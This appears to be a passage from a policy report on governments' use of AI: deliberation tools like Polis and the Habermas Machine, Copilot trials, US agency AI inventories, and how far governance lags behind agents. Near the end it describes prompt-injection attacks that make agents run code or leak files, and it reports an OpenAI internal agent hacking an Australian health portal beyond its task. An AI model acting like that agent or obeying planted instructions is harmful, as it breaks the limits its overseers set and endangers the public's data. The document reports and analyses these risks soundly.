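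Polis became well known after Taiwan's Sunflower protest movement took it up in 2014 and 2015. vTaiwan, an open consultation process, then used it to help work out how to regulate Uber. According to *Conversation Networks* (2025), discussions before the vote produced good statements, Polis found the ones that drew support across groups, and meetings with the interested parties turned those into policy recommendations. In 2016, Taiwan's transport ministry created a class of licensed taxis that passengers can book through an app. Polis was one step in a process that also involved negotiation, so the rule isn't evidence of how much the software contributed.

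vTaiwan has also used Polis on AI regulation. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports on a workshop in December 2024, where participants discussed the five statements that had most divided people online. Average opinion on one statement moved from −0.17, slightly against, to 0.69, clearly in favour. ChatGPT summarised what each opinion group believed. This was a single workshop, and people who give up a day to discuss AI rules may be unusually willing to change their minds.

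Polis, which asks people to vote on short statements, can involve far more people than a meeting can. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, found that the largest, run by the German political movement Aufstehen, had 33,547 participants and more than two million votes, or about 60 each. Austria ran five Polis conversations alongside its 2022 climate assembly, in which citizens met over six weekends. But votes don't record people's reasons, which an official may need to find a compromise that nobody has suggested.

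### Drafting common ground with the Habermas Machine

A language model can work with people's reasons as well as their votes. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the theorist Jürgen Habermas. It handles a question such as "Should we lower the voting age to 16?" like this:

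1. About five people each write a short opinion in private. The average length was 65 words.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. Another model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, as in an election, and selects the winners.
5. The participants rank these statements themselves and write private criticisms of the one they like best.
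6. The models draft new statements that take the criticisms into account, and the group ranks those too.

The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question. The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK and included a comparison with human mediators in 75 groups. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers accounted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the two kinds summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority view.

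The human mediators were participants whom the researchers picked at random, trained and offered a bonus, so the experiment provides little evidence about professional mediators.

The criticisms improved the statements. In three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 percent of the time. They might have preferred it because they had put more work into it, so another experiment included some revised statements from a machine that hadn't been given the criticisms. Participants ranked those lower.

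The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the share of a group that agreed with a position and the share that disagreed. A group split three to two scores 20 points, and a group split four to one scores 60. Groups scored higher after discussion through the machine, but not after participants had simply exchanged opinions. Support for the majority position also rose, so some of the new agreement came from people moving towards the majority.

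The team replicated the experiment in the same paper, with similar results, in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of UK residents. Later work has mostly extended or criticised the machine instead of repeating its comparison with human mediators. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, consider how to involve larger groups. They warn that a statement written to please thousands might have little substance and would be hard to check against a thousand opinions. For 1,000 residents, they suggest forming 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each, then combining the tables in ten clusters and then combining the clusters. Participants could inspect the statement at every level. This was untested when they proposed it, and each table would be twice the size of the groups in the original experiments.

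*Habermolt* (2026) observes that people still have to read, write and come back, however fast the mediator works, and proposes AI representatives that deliberate on their behalf. This would save participants a lot of time, but it would also move the system away from non-agentic AI. Participants may find out only later what their representative accepted, whereas they could have objected to a draft statement they read themselves.

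### Lost views, missing mandates and ignored results

A summary can omit an important point that only one person raises. For example, if a safety institute consults on a draft rule for reporting AI incidents, a single hospital engineer might point out that the rule would miss failures that staff correct before anyone is hurt. Without human help, the transport department's tool found about 75 percent of the themes that analysts had found. The ranking comparison in the disability benefits evaluation excluded themes that appeared in fewer than 5 percent of replies, so its reassuring result doesn't cover rare views.

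Human analysts lose rare views too. The transport department's guidance recommends building the list of themes from a sample of 100 to 200 replies. If 1 percent of respondents make a point, the chance that it appears at all in a sample of n is:

P(at least one) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

That is 63 percent for 100 replies and 87 percent for 200. An AI tool can process every reply, and the transport tool lists rare themes as "golden insights", which helps if an official reads the list. The water review's staff also read the replies from the main interested parties by hand, a sensible precaution for any technical subject.

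In a drafting tool, the voting rule determines how much a minority counts. Suppose five people would rate one statement 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1 out of ten, and another 7, 7, 7, 7 and 6. The first wins under a rule that maximises the total, even though one person hates it, while the second wins under a rule that protects the least satisfied person. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues reported that the machine at first weighted minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, then gave them extra weight after the criticisms. They also warned that models may misjudge people who write in non-standard English. The British evaluations found no difference in accuracy by disability or other recorded characteristics, though they tested sorting, not drafting.

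Critics also object that a good summary of consultation replies doesn't give anyone a mandate, because respondents choose to take part and a popular theme among 2,207 replies may be unpopular in the country. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites the scholar Volpe, who argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation because people need the freedom to work out their own positions. CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* similarly argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation. Participants in the Habermas Machine never talk to each other, so they can't build trust. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the machine doesn't inform them either. Five people who know little about AI agents could therefore agree on a rule that wouldn't work.

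Organisers can answer part of this by choosing participants at random from the whole population, giving them evidence from experts, and using the software alongside meetings, as Austria and Taiwan did. The result is still advice until a legislature or minister adopts it. If AI let people "talk to a city", as Aguirre hopes, officials would get better advice but wouldn't have to take it.

Officials can ignore the results of a consultation. The UK government says that Consult helped speed up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator, but that doesn't show that the replies changed the decision. In Scotland, the government announced a Bill on cosmetic procedures on 6 May 2025, before it had published its response to the consultation. Officials had already analysed the replies, so they may well have used them, but the public couldn't check. A government could publish the themes before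 it decides, then state which ones it rejected and why. Faster sorting makes it easier to publish the themes in time.

### AI-written comments

The same fall in costs helps people who want to distort a consultation. Consult sorted the water replies for about half a penny each, and a language model can write a plausible reply for a similar amount. On the Scottish question described above, reviewers found 329 mentions of the top theme and 142 of the third. Sending in 200 AI-written replies that raised the third theme would have put it at the top, even if no more people held that view.

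Organised campaigns already make sorting replies harder. The Incubator for AI separately tested Consult on replies that came through a campaign on a third-party website. Two reviewers scored 0.48 against each other, and Consult scored 0.42 and 0.46 against them. Consult scored 0.86 in a later round with one reviewer per reply, perhaps because officials had revised the themes. The campaign replies probably came from real people with real worries, so officials can't simply discard replies that look coordinated.

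Checking identities would make flooding harder, but would put off people who have reason to stay anonymous, such as employees of an AI company. A better defence is to use open consultations to collect arguments and facts, not to measure support by counting replies. Two hundred copies of an argument then count once. If officials want to know how many people agree, they can put the arguments to a random sample, whose members an outsider can't easily replace with software. Polis needs the same protection, because fake accounts that vote alike could form their own group and block every statement that the real groups agree on.

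### Why a tool that finds agreement could also steer

Another danger is that the AI system that talks to real participants can influence them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. People rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, talked by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

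The AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments clearly beat it. In another experiment, the AI persuaded people to give more than three times as much extra money to Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human speed and length, the AI lost its lead over debaters who had practised against it. The number of fact-checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people could barely tell which claims were false.

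Five to ten months later, the AI's influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading is reassuring about elections far in the future, but less so about consultations, which usually record people's views straight after the discussion, when the effect is strongest.

The Habermas Machine doesn't argue with anyone, so these figures don't apply to it directly. But it contains a model that predicts which wording each person will accept. Suppose it drafts 32 statements on liability for AI agents, and six would please the group about equally. An operator who favours weak liability could choose the weakest of the six every time. Participants would sincerely endorse the result without having been told anything false. In 2024 the researchers looked for signs that bias in the machine's statements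 had shifted people's opinions, and found none. But that system wasn't designed to steer people, so the finding doesn't cover a dishonest operator.

The danger is greater if the tool also coaches people one at a time, which Tessler and colleagues suggested in 2026 as a way to help less confident participants. They warned that an AI coach that builds rapport with people could manipulate them. Coaching also involves the kind of long private conversation in which Hackenburg and colleagues found the AI they tested most persuasive.

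Google DeepMind, whose parent company would be bound by AI rules, built the Habermas Machine. A government that used such a mediator for a debate on AI regulation would depend on a regulated firm for an unusually sensitive task. The government could reduce this risk by running mediators from two unrelated developers on the same opinions, publishing all the candidate statements, and limiting how much the system writes. Consult's code is public, so outsiders can inspect the process, though not necessarily the language model that tags responses.

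### A trial with a real decision

People may easily accept a statement when nothing depends on it. A convincing trial of AI mediation would therefore need a public body to promise to follow the result. A safety institute could identify two lawful and affordable incident-reporting rules and commit to adopting whichever the participants chose. It would recruit a random sample of the public, give everyone the same briefing, and randomly assign groups to the AI mediator, a professional human mediator or an ordinary discussion.

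Afterwards, each participant would answer two questions privately: whether the group's statement represented their view, and whether they would accept a decision based on it. The institute should report the answers separately for people who began in the majority and in the minority:

representation gap = share of the majority who felt represented − share of the minority who did

If 80 percent of the majority and 40 percent of the minority felt represented under the human mediator, and 76 and 61 percent did under the AI, the gap would shrink from 40 points to 15. The AI would have done better for the minority, whose views critics expect it to flatten. A high average could hide the opposite result, in which the minority felt less represented under the AI.

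The institute could test its sorting tool at the same time. Researchers would add a few replies containing rare but important points to the written consultation, along with several hundred AI-written ones, without telling the staff who analyse it. They would then count how many of the important points reached the final summary and check whether the AI-written replies changed its conclusions. The researchers would remove the planted replies before the institute made its decision.

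Six months later, they would ask the participants both questions again. If agreement faded much faster in the AI groups than in the others, the mediator probably talked people into the statement.

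## Whether governments have adopted these tools

Officials already use some of the tools described so far, such as Consult in Britain and San Francisco's legal search tool. Broader counts show that governments adopted AI quickly between 2023 and 2025, but mostly to give staff a general-purpose chatbot or to help run existing services. There is much less evidence that the bodies responsible for governing AI use it for that work.

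These counts mostly measure how governments used an opportunity that has now passed. The American figures cover most of the period before agents, from 2023, soon after the first capable chatbots, to 2025, when agents were spreading in companies. The counts also combine different kinds of adoption, such as an official asking a general chatbot to summarise a paper and a benefits agency using specialised software to sort claims. The plan depends most on AI regulators and safety institutes using AI to do their own jobs, although the other uses may help staff save time and learn what AI gets wrong.

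### General assistants

In 2025, more than three quarters of the largest US agencies each gave at least 10,000 employees access to a major chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* attributes this figure to an official at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. The figure measures access, not how much employees used the chatbots or what they gained.

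From October to December 2024, 20,000 staff in twelve British public bodies had trial licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 days a year.

The trial relied on staff's own estimates of the time they saved. A survey near the end asked them to pick a range for their average daily saving, from less than 5 minutes to more than an hour. Analysts took the middle of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes and averaged the answers. Only 7,115 people responded. If everyone else in the trial had saved nothing, the average would have been about 9 minutes. That assumption is extreme, because around 80 percent of licence holders were using Copilot at least once a month, but people who liked it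 were probably more likely to answer. The Government Digital Service advised reading the savings alongside other research. Ministers were more confident, and a statement to UK Parliament (2025) called the methodology "robust".

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the twelve bodies, looked more closely at how staff used its own 1,000 licences. Staff kept a diary of each task they did with Copilot during one week and estimated how long it would have taken without it. Analysts counted the time as a loss when staff threw away Copilot's output or did a task only because they had Copilot. After this adjustment, the average saving on a data analysis task fell from 2 hours to 0.6, and generating an image went from saving 1.5 hours to losing half an hour. Drafting a document still saved 1.3 hours.

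The department also watched 11 staff do set tasks with and without Copilot. Copilot users summarised reports more accurately, and in about 13 minutes instead of 42. They made slides faster, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the others scored 5. They were slower and less accurate at analysing data in Excel, although diary keepers believed Copilot had saved them time on that task. The sample is too small to draw firm conclusions, but the Excel result is a reason to doubt people's own estimates of the time they save.

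*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) is best known for finding no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity. This is weak evidence against a gain, because measuring productivity was "not a key aim" and the department collected little data on it. Some staff spent the time on strategic work, and others on training or a walk at lunch. To show a gain, the department would have had to measure whether teams produced more or better work. It could have compared the work of staff who were randomly selected for a licence, who received about 30 percent of the licences, with that of similar colleagues who weren't selected.

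The Department for Work and Pensions surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 non-users and compared them, adjusting for differences in their jobs, backgrounds and attitudes to AI. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) estimates that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. However, the estimate relies on what staff reported, and the department had no measurements from before the trial. Users had also volunteered or been nominated for their licences.

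| Trial | Licences | Answers behind the estimate | Comparison with non-users | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve UK public bodies | 20,000 | 7,115 | None | 26 minutes saved a day |
| Business and Trade | 1,000 | 300 diaries | A few interviews and set tasks | Between 1.3 hours saved and 0.6 hours lost per task, depending on the task |
| Work and Pensions | 3,549 | 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users | Yes, but without random assignment | 19 minutes saved a day |

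Both departments were among the twelve bodies, so the three results are not independent. Together they make it plausible that officials save some minutes a day, at least on routine writing. Officials who write rules for AI may save less. Legal and policy staff at the business department found Copilot less suitable because their work depends on context and exact wording, and policy teams in the larger trial struggled when sources contained contrasting opinions.

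Microsoft's *What happens when you give 20000 people Copilot* reports that nine of the twelve bodies kept their Copilot licences and that the UK government has since expanded to 31,000. Microsoft sells the product, so it has an incentive to publicise the renewals. In April 2025, the Department for Work and Pensions also gave all its staff a free version that isn't connected to the department's own data.

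In Australia, more than 2,000 people from over 50 agencies contributed to the evaluation of a similar trial. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings* records worries that the public service would become locked in to one supplier and that staff would lack deep knowledge of their subjects. Critics of the plan have similar fears. The American, British and Australian figures don't cover adoption by the EU's institutions or by governments known for their digital services, such as Estonia's and Singapore's.

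### Tools for particular functions

US law requires federal agencies to list their uses of AI, although the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report off-the-shelf commercial products together in a separate category. The main inventory therefore gives more information about tools for particular functions than about general chatbots.

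Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) combines three years of inventories of AI uses with federal job listings and interviews with technologists from eight agencies. Agencies reported 710 uses in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025, which was 69 percent more than in 2024.

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the exact total as 3,611 but puts the growth at 105 percent. The article and the Brookings study seem to start from different totals for 2024, since the article uses 1,757 and the Brookings percentages imply about 2,130. They also differ on how many agencies reported, with 56 in the article and 41 in the Brookings study. FedScoop's growth figure is close to Brookings', so the lower rate is safer to use.

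Part of that growth came from better reporting. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had started to include research uses and hadn't changed its strategy much. Without NASA, the total rose by about 51 percent. Some agencies also listed ordinary statistical software such as R and Stata. But the inventories leave out the AI that DOGE deployed.

Nearly 60 percent of the listed tools with a reported stage were at the pilot stage or earlier, and agencies had retired about 9 percent of the total. That leaves perhaps a third, or roughly 1,100 tools, in operation across the civilian government.

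In each of the three years, five large agencies reported over half of all uses. Between 2024 and 2025, the average number of uses per agency rose from 114 to 211 at agencies with more than 15,000 employees, from 32 to 48 at midsize agencies, and from four to five at those with fewer than 1,000 employees. The large agencies' share of uses grew from 69 to 76 percent. If Brookings counted NASA among them, as its size suggests, the share without NASA grew only to about 73 percent. Large agencies still added uses faster, which is a bad sign for the plan, because an AI safety institute is more like a small agency than like the Department of Veterans Affairs.

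Agencies use the tools for the kinds of work they already did. Over half of the Justice Department's uses support law enforcement, about half of the Social Security Administration's help deliver benefits and other services, and 45 percent of Veterans Affairs' involve health care.

The rules for risky uses of AI can miss non-agentic tools in particular. Under President Biden, agencies had to flag systems that affected people's rights or safety and would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. The Trump administration replaced this with a "high-impact" label for systems whose output is the "principal basis" for a decision or action. A tool that leaves the decision to a person can easily fall outside that definition, even if the person nearly always follows its advice.

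Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the two years and found 32 that had lost their high-risk status, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department. In more than half of these cases, the agency argued that the tool wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Two agencies in the same department applied this test differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement decided that such tools weren't high-impact, while Customs and Border Protection kept the label. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden policies, told FedScoop that it is much easier to determine whether AI is part of a decision at all than whether it is the principal basis.

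Agencies left out some of the required information about safeguards, such as testing, monitoring or appeals, for more than 85 percent of the operating tools labeled high-impact. They may have taken precautions that they didn't record, but outsiders can't tell.

Some tools check the government's own staff and spending. The Administration for Children and Families, part of the health department, uses two to find job descriptions and grants that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes. The OMB official who gave the chatbot figure suggested using AI to keep management and spending consistent with "presidential intent". Existing practice is therefore close to what Rozenshtein warned about, software that compares every memo with the president's preferences.

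### What slows agencies down

Agencies need people who understand AI to choose tools and check them. Just under 3 percent of the 56,000 technical jobs that the federal government has advertised since 2016 mentioned AI. The share had reached about 8 percent by 2024, after Biden ordered a hiring drive, with 318 such listings that year. Hiring then fell as the second Trump administration cut the workforce. Between the start of 2025 and the Brookings study in April 2026, the government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. If the two counts are comparable, the monthly rate of listings dropped by about 60 percent.

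The cuts may also have removed many of the newest experts. At least a quarter of the AI listings dated from 2024 or later, so some of the people hired were probably still on probation, when agencies can dismiss them most easily. Brookings couldn't determine how many left.

Pay makes it harder for the US government to replace technical staff. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that supports the Trump administration's approach, points out that most federal employees can't earn a salary above $195,200, while the median software engineer at leading AI companies earns over $500,000. Even so, the U.S. Tech Force, a new federal programme for technologists, received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. Its fellows serve only one or two years, and Brookings argues that permanent staff are needed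 to keep knowledge in government after they leave.

Government budgeting and approval processes suit software that changes slowly. Agencies start planning their budgets 18 months before the financial year begins. If the length of tasks that AI can handle doubles every seven months, it grows nearly sixfold in that time, so an agency has to request money for systems that it can't yet describe. Security officials approve a system as it stands on one date, and a major change can trigger a new review. An agency that wants to survey the public about a tool may wait six to nine months for permission under the Paperwork Reduction Act.

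Contractors helped develop 72 percent of the deployed AI tools whose developers are known, while projects that agencies hadn't yet deployed were split about equally between in-house and contracted work. Agencies may be building up their own skills, in which case more in-house tools would be in operation later, or their own prototypes may tend to stall. The data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but if in-house prototypes do tend to stall, agencies will depend more on vendors as they adopt more AI.

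Technologists who had successfully expanded a pilot project told Brookings that a supportive boss had explicitly given them room to experiment. White House directives under both presidents also helped. Brookings thinks DOGE may have made other staff reluctant to try AI by openly linking it to job cuts.

### Vaintrob's adoption gap

Vaintrob warned in *The AI Adoption Gap* (April 2025) that such obstacles would leave the US government further and further behind private companies. Private job listings were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and public-sector staff reported using it less than most Americans. Agencies had old computer systems, few experts and undigitised records. Their staff also had little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose if it failed. Companies face competitors, and those that use AI well gain money and experience that make the next system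 easier to adopt.

Vaintrob adds that a constant delay matters more as AI improves faster. Suppose government systems are always 14 months behind those of companies, and the length of tasks that AI can handle doubles every seven months. When companies' systems can do one-hour tasks, the government's can do 15-minute tasks, a gap of 45 minutes. Fourteen months later, the limits are four hours and one hour, a gap of three hours, though the ratio is still four to one.

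She advises starting early, before a crisis forces agencies to hurry, and proceeding carefully. AI could shift power to whoever controls it, agencies could rely on systems that fail in critical settings, and rival countries might see fast adoption as a threat and speed up their own.

Vaintrob therefore prefers measures that make adoption both faster and safer, such as hiring technical staff, improving how agencies manage data, and setting simple rules for low-risk uses. She wants only the most important safeguards, automated where possible, because she expects overstretched agencies to drop burdensome ones, most likely during a crisis, when they need them most.

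If adoption stays slow anyway, Vaintrob fears two outcomes. The first, which she calls state capacity collapse, is that the government becomes too ineffective to deal with AI's dangers. To prepare, she would build up independent auditors who could stand in for the government, support governance bodies in countries such as Britain and the Netherlands, and work directly with AI companies on safety. This fallback is in tension with the essay's own warning about companies regulating themselves. The second is a rush, in which a crisis or a sudden change of priorities leads the government to install advanced AI before it knows how to manage it. For that, she would have teams of experts ready to join agencies at short notice, along with tested procedures and a list of common mistakes.

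The 2026 data support some of these claims and can't test others:

| Claim from April 2025 | Evidence by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Technical talent will stay scarce | Supported. Listings for AI jobs fell after 2024 |
| Purchasing and approval rules will keep slowing agencies | Supported, mainly by interviews and the complaints of agencies and suppliers |
| Agents will be especially hard for governments to adopt | Supported by reports that some agencies have delayed or dropped them |
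| Government adoption is slow | Mixed. Reported uses rose fivefold in two years, but most were not in operation |
| The gap with private companies will widen | Untested. The inventories have no private-sector equivalent |
| The military dominates federal spending on AI | Untested. The Pentagon doesn't report to the inventory |

Researchers would have to ask agencies and companies of similar size the same questions for several years to test whether the gap is widening. McKinsey's survey of companies can't be compared with the federal inventory, because the survey counts organisations and the inventory counts applications.

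There are early signs of the rush Vaintrob describes, brought on by a change of political priorities instead of a disaster. DOGE's hurried review of housing regulations fits her description. Agencies' response to an April 2026 deadline may also fit. They had to bring certain high-impact tools up to minimum standards or stop using them, and several changed their inventories around that time. Some added detail, and some removed the high-impact label. They may have had good reasons, but Vaintrob would expect the same changes from an agency without enough staff to meet the standards. She had also criticised vague categories such as "rights impacting", and the category that replaced it is vague too.

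Collapse is harder to see in these figures because more agencies report using AI each year. But the inventories count only tools, and an agency can acquire many tools while losing the people who know whether they work.

### AI regulators and safety institutes

Vaintrob hoped agencies involved in governing AI would be among the first to benefit. For example, the office that enforces export controls could monitor compliance automatically, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could test new AI systems rapidly. Little public evidence shows this has happened. In their coverage of the 2025 inventory, Brookings, FedScoop and Government Executive identify no such tool at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates advanced models. The UK AI Security Institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which took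 part in the Copilot trial, but the published results don't separate the institute's staff from other participants. None of these counts or trials covers the EU AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the EU AI Act.

Even so, the three bodies may use AI. The American inventory generally exempts basic research and national security work, which make up much of what CAISI does. The bodies' staff include machine learning specialists, who probably use chatbots and coding assistants every day. But other governments can't learn from this private use whether AI reads safety reports well or how many dangers it misses.

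Funding is one clue to adoption. The US Technology Modernization Fund gave $10 million to the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), out of $51 million for AI projects. The State Department received $18.2 million from the same round to use generative AI in diplomacy. Brookings doesn't describe what the institute did with its share.

Such tools could help CAISI, which is short of staff and money. It has only 20 to 30 full-time employees and had received $30 million in total since 2024, with no regular annual funding, according to the America First Policy Institute. Britain has committed over $330 million to its institute. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI about 15 tasks, including evaluating models for chemical and biological weapons risks, helping to collect intelligence on foreign AI projects and advising agencies on their own tests, but building AI tools for its own use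 is not among them.

An office assistant would do little to change this. The 19 to 26 minutes a day saved in the British trials are about 4 to 6 percent of a working day, which for a staff of 25 would equal one extra employee or slightly more. To keep up with 15 tasks, CAISI would need tools that take over much of the testing or reading, and it would have to check that they worked.

An institute would also have to choose whose models to use. CAISI has agreements with OpenAI and xAI to evaluate their models, so other developers and the public would have good reason to ask whether it also used those models to do the evaluating. An institute could answer in the format of the inventory, publishing an entry for each tool that lists its purpose, its supplier, the person who checks its output and its error rate on past cases. These entries would let legislators see whether AI was helping without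 revealing the details of the institute's tests.

### Agents inside government

Some federal agencies have delayed or abandoned plans for AI agents because they don't know how to secure them. CAISI has reported that such concerns "hinder adoption today", and the Labor Department's chief AI officer says that agents need stricter safety measures than other AI tools.

Governments have reason to worry about prompt injection, since an attacker can plant instructions in an ordinary email or web page. A chatbot that follows them might only produce a misleading summary. An agent with access to an official's mailbox and files can do more damage. Researchers have shown that attackers can make agents run unauthorised code, send out sensitive files, or write convincing fraudulent messages to the victim's contacts.

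The America First Policy Institute considers the delay in adopting agents a problem and wants NIST to publish security guidance with lighter requirements for routine office work than for defence. It also wants CAISI to help agencies adopt agents faster. The delay is useful to people who want agencies to adopt non-agentic tools first, because some civilian agencies have not yet begun using agents, although many of the companies they regulate have. The delay was unplanned and could end as soon as NIST or a supplier offers a security standard that agencies accept.

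The military may move sooner, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has made a faster purchasing route the default for AI tools. The Pentagon is exempt from the inventory, so the public can't count its agents. Neither Brookings nor FedScoop separates agents from tools in its civilian figures, so it isn't clear whether any agency has adopted agents without using simpler tools first.

Agencies may also acquire agents without deciding to, because a supplier could add agent features to an assistant that thousands of officials already have. An agency can prevent this with a contract that requires the supplier to keep such features off until the agency has tested and approved them.

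## Whether governance capacity can keep pace with AI agents

Public bodies usually start using AI later than the companies they regulate, and agents keep improving during the delay. By the summer of 2026, AI agents had already broken into several companies and a government website, so the pre-agent period is over for agents of that kind. Governments can still try to get protections working before more capable agents arrive, but whether they succeed depends on the order in which capabilities appear. They could also create a new pre-agent period by holding back the most autonomous systems.

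### The lag in numbers

Suppose the time horizon of AI systems doubles every D months, and a government's systems run L months behind those of private actors. Private systems then handle longer tasks by a factor of:

ratio = 2^(L/D)

An agency can easily fall 24 months behind if it requests money 18 months ahead and then spends six months on purchasing and security approval. If the time horizon of AI systems doubles every seven months, private systems can then handle tasks about 11 times as long as the government's systems can. If it doubles every four months, the ratio is 64.

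The result depends heavily on the estimate of D. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days on its new set of tasks and 165 days on its old one. With a two-year lag, those figures give ratios of about 48 and 22.

When time horizons double steadily, the gap between private and government horizons grows in hours while their ratio stays constant, as the earlier example of a 14-month lag showed. The gap in hours is H × (1 − 2^(−L/D)), where H is the private time horizon, L is the lag and D is the doubling time, so it grows as fast as H does. The growing gap in hours matters if longer tasks bring new dangers, such as a break-in that takes weeks of work. The constant ratio means that the government stays the same number of months behind.

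The ratio rises only if governments get slower or AI progress speeds up, and there are signs that AI progress is speeding up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that in October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the company's own use of AI. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most useful. If the doubling time of the time horizon also halved, from seven months to three and a half, a two-year lag would produce a ratio of more than 100 instead of 11.

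The ratio depends only on L/D, so halving the government's lag (L) has the same effect as doubling the agents' doubling time (D). Faster purchasing reduces L, while a deliberately created pre-agent period raises D. To keep the ratio at four or less, a government's lag can be at most 14 months if the doubling time is seven months, and at most eight months if it is four.

### Why the ratio is a poor measure of capacity

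A ratio of 64 doesn't mean that private agents are 64 times as capable, because the time horizon measures difficulty by human working time, and multiplying that time by the same factor doesn't always make a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If private systems can handle 16-hour tasks and the government's systems 15-minute tasks, the government's systems could reach 30 minutes with very little improvement, which would halve the ratio.

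METR's tasks are also tidier than real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI completes much shorter tasks inside OpenAI and Google than benchmarks suggest, based on data about the companies' internal use. He says OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If he is right, D is longer in real work and governments lose less by being late. His data don't cover Anthropic, which hasn't published similarly detailed figures.

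In November, METR added more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This weakness in judgement may slow agents down, but it also limits the tools a safety institute would most want, since designing evaluations is a large part of its job.

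The measurements were also approaching their upper limit in early 2026. In March, METR (2026) warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysts' choices as the best models solved more of its tasks. Fixing one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. That correction matters little for the lag argument, because at a doubling time of four months it equals less than six weeks of progress. The November update raised the limit with tasks that would take people far longer, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

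A regulator also doesn't need to match the capabilities of the agents it governs. A tool that summarises incident reports well stays useful even if the agents in the reports can work alone for a month. An agent's time horizon doesn't measure whether the regulator can make a company hand over the reports or whether anyone acts on them.

### How long authorities took to respond

The break-in at Australia's Medicare statistics portal is unusually well documented because a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government body and then hacked the portal of another, Services Australia.

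| Step | Date in 2026 | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's staff find the email in a daily check | 11 September | 84 |
| Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 19 September | 92 |

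Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* dates the breach to 18 June, which adds a day to the count before the email. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted the investigation to examine why government systems hadn't detected the breach.

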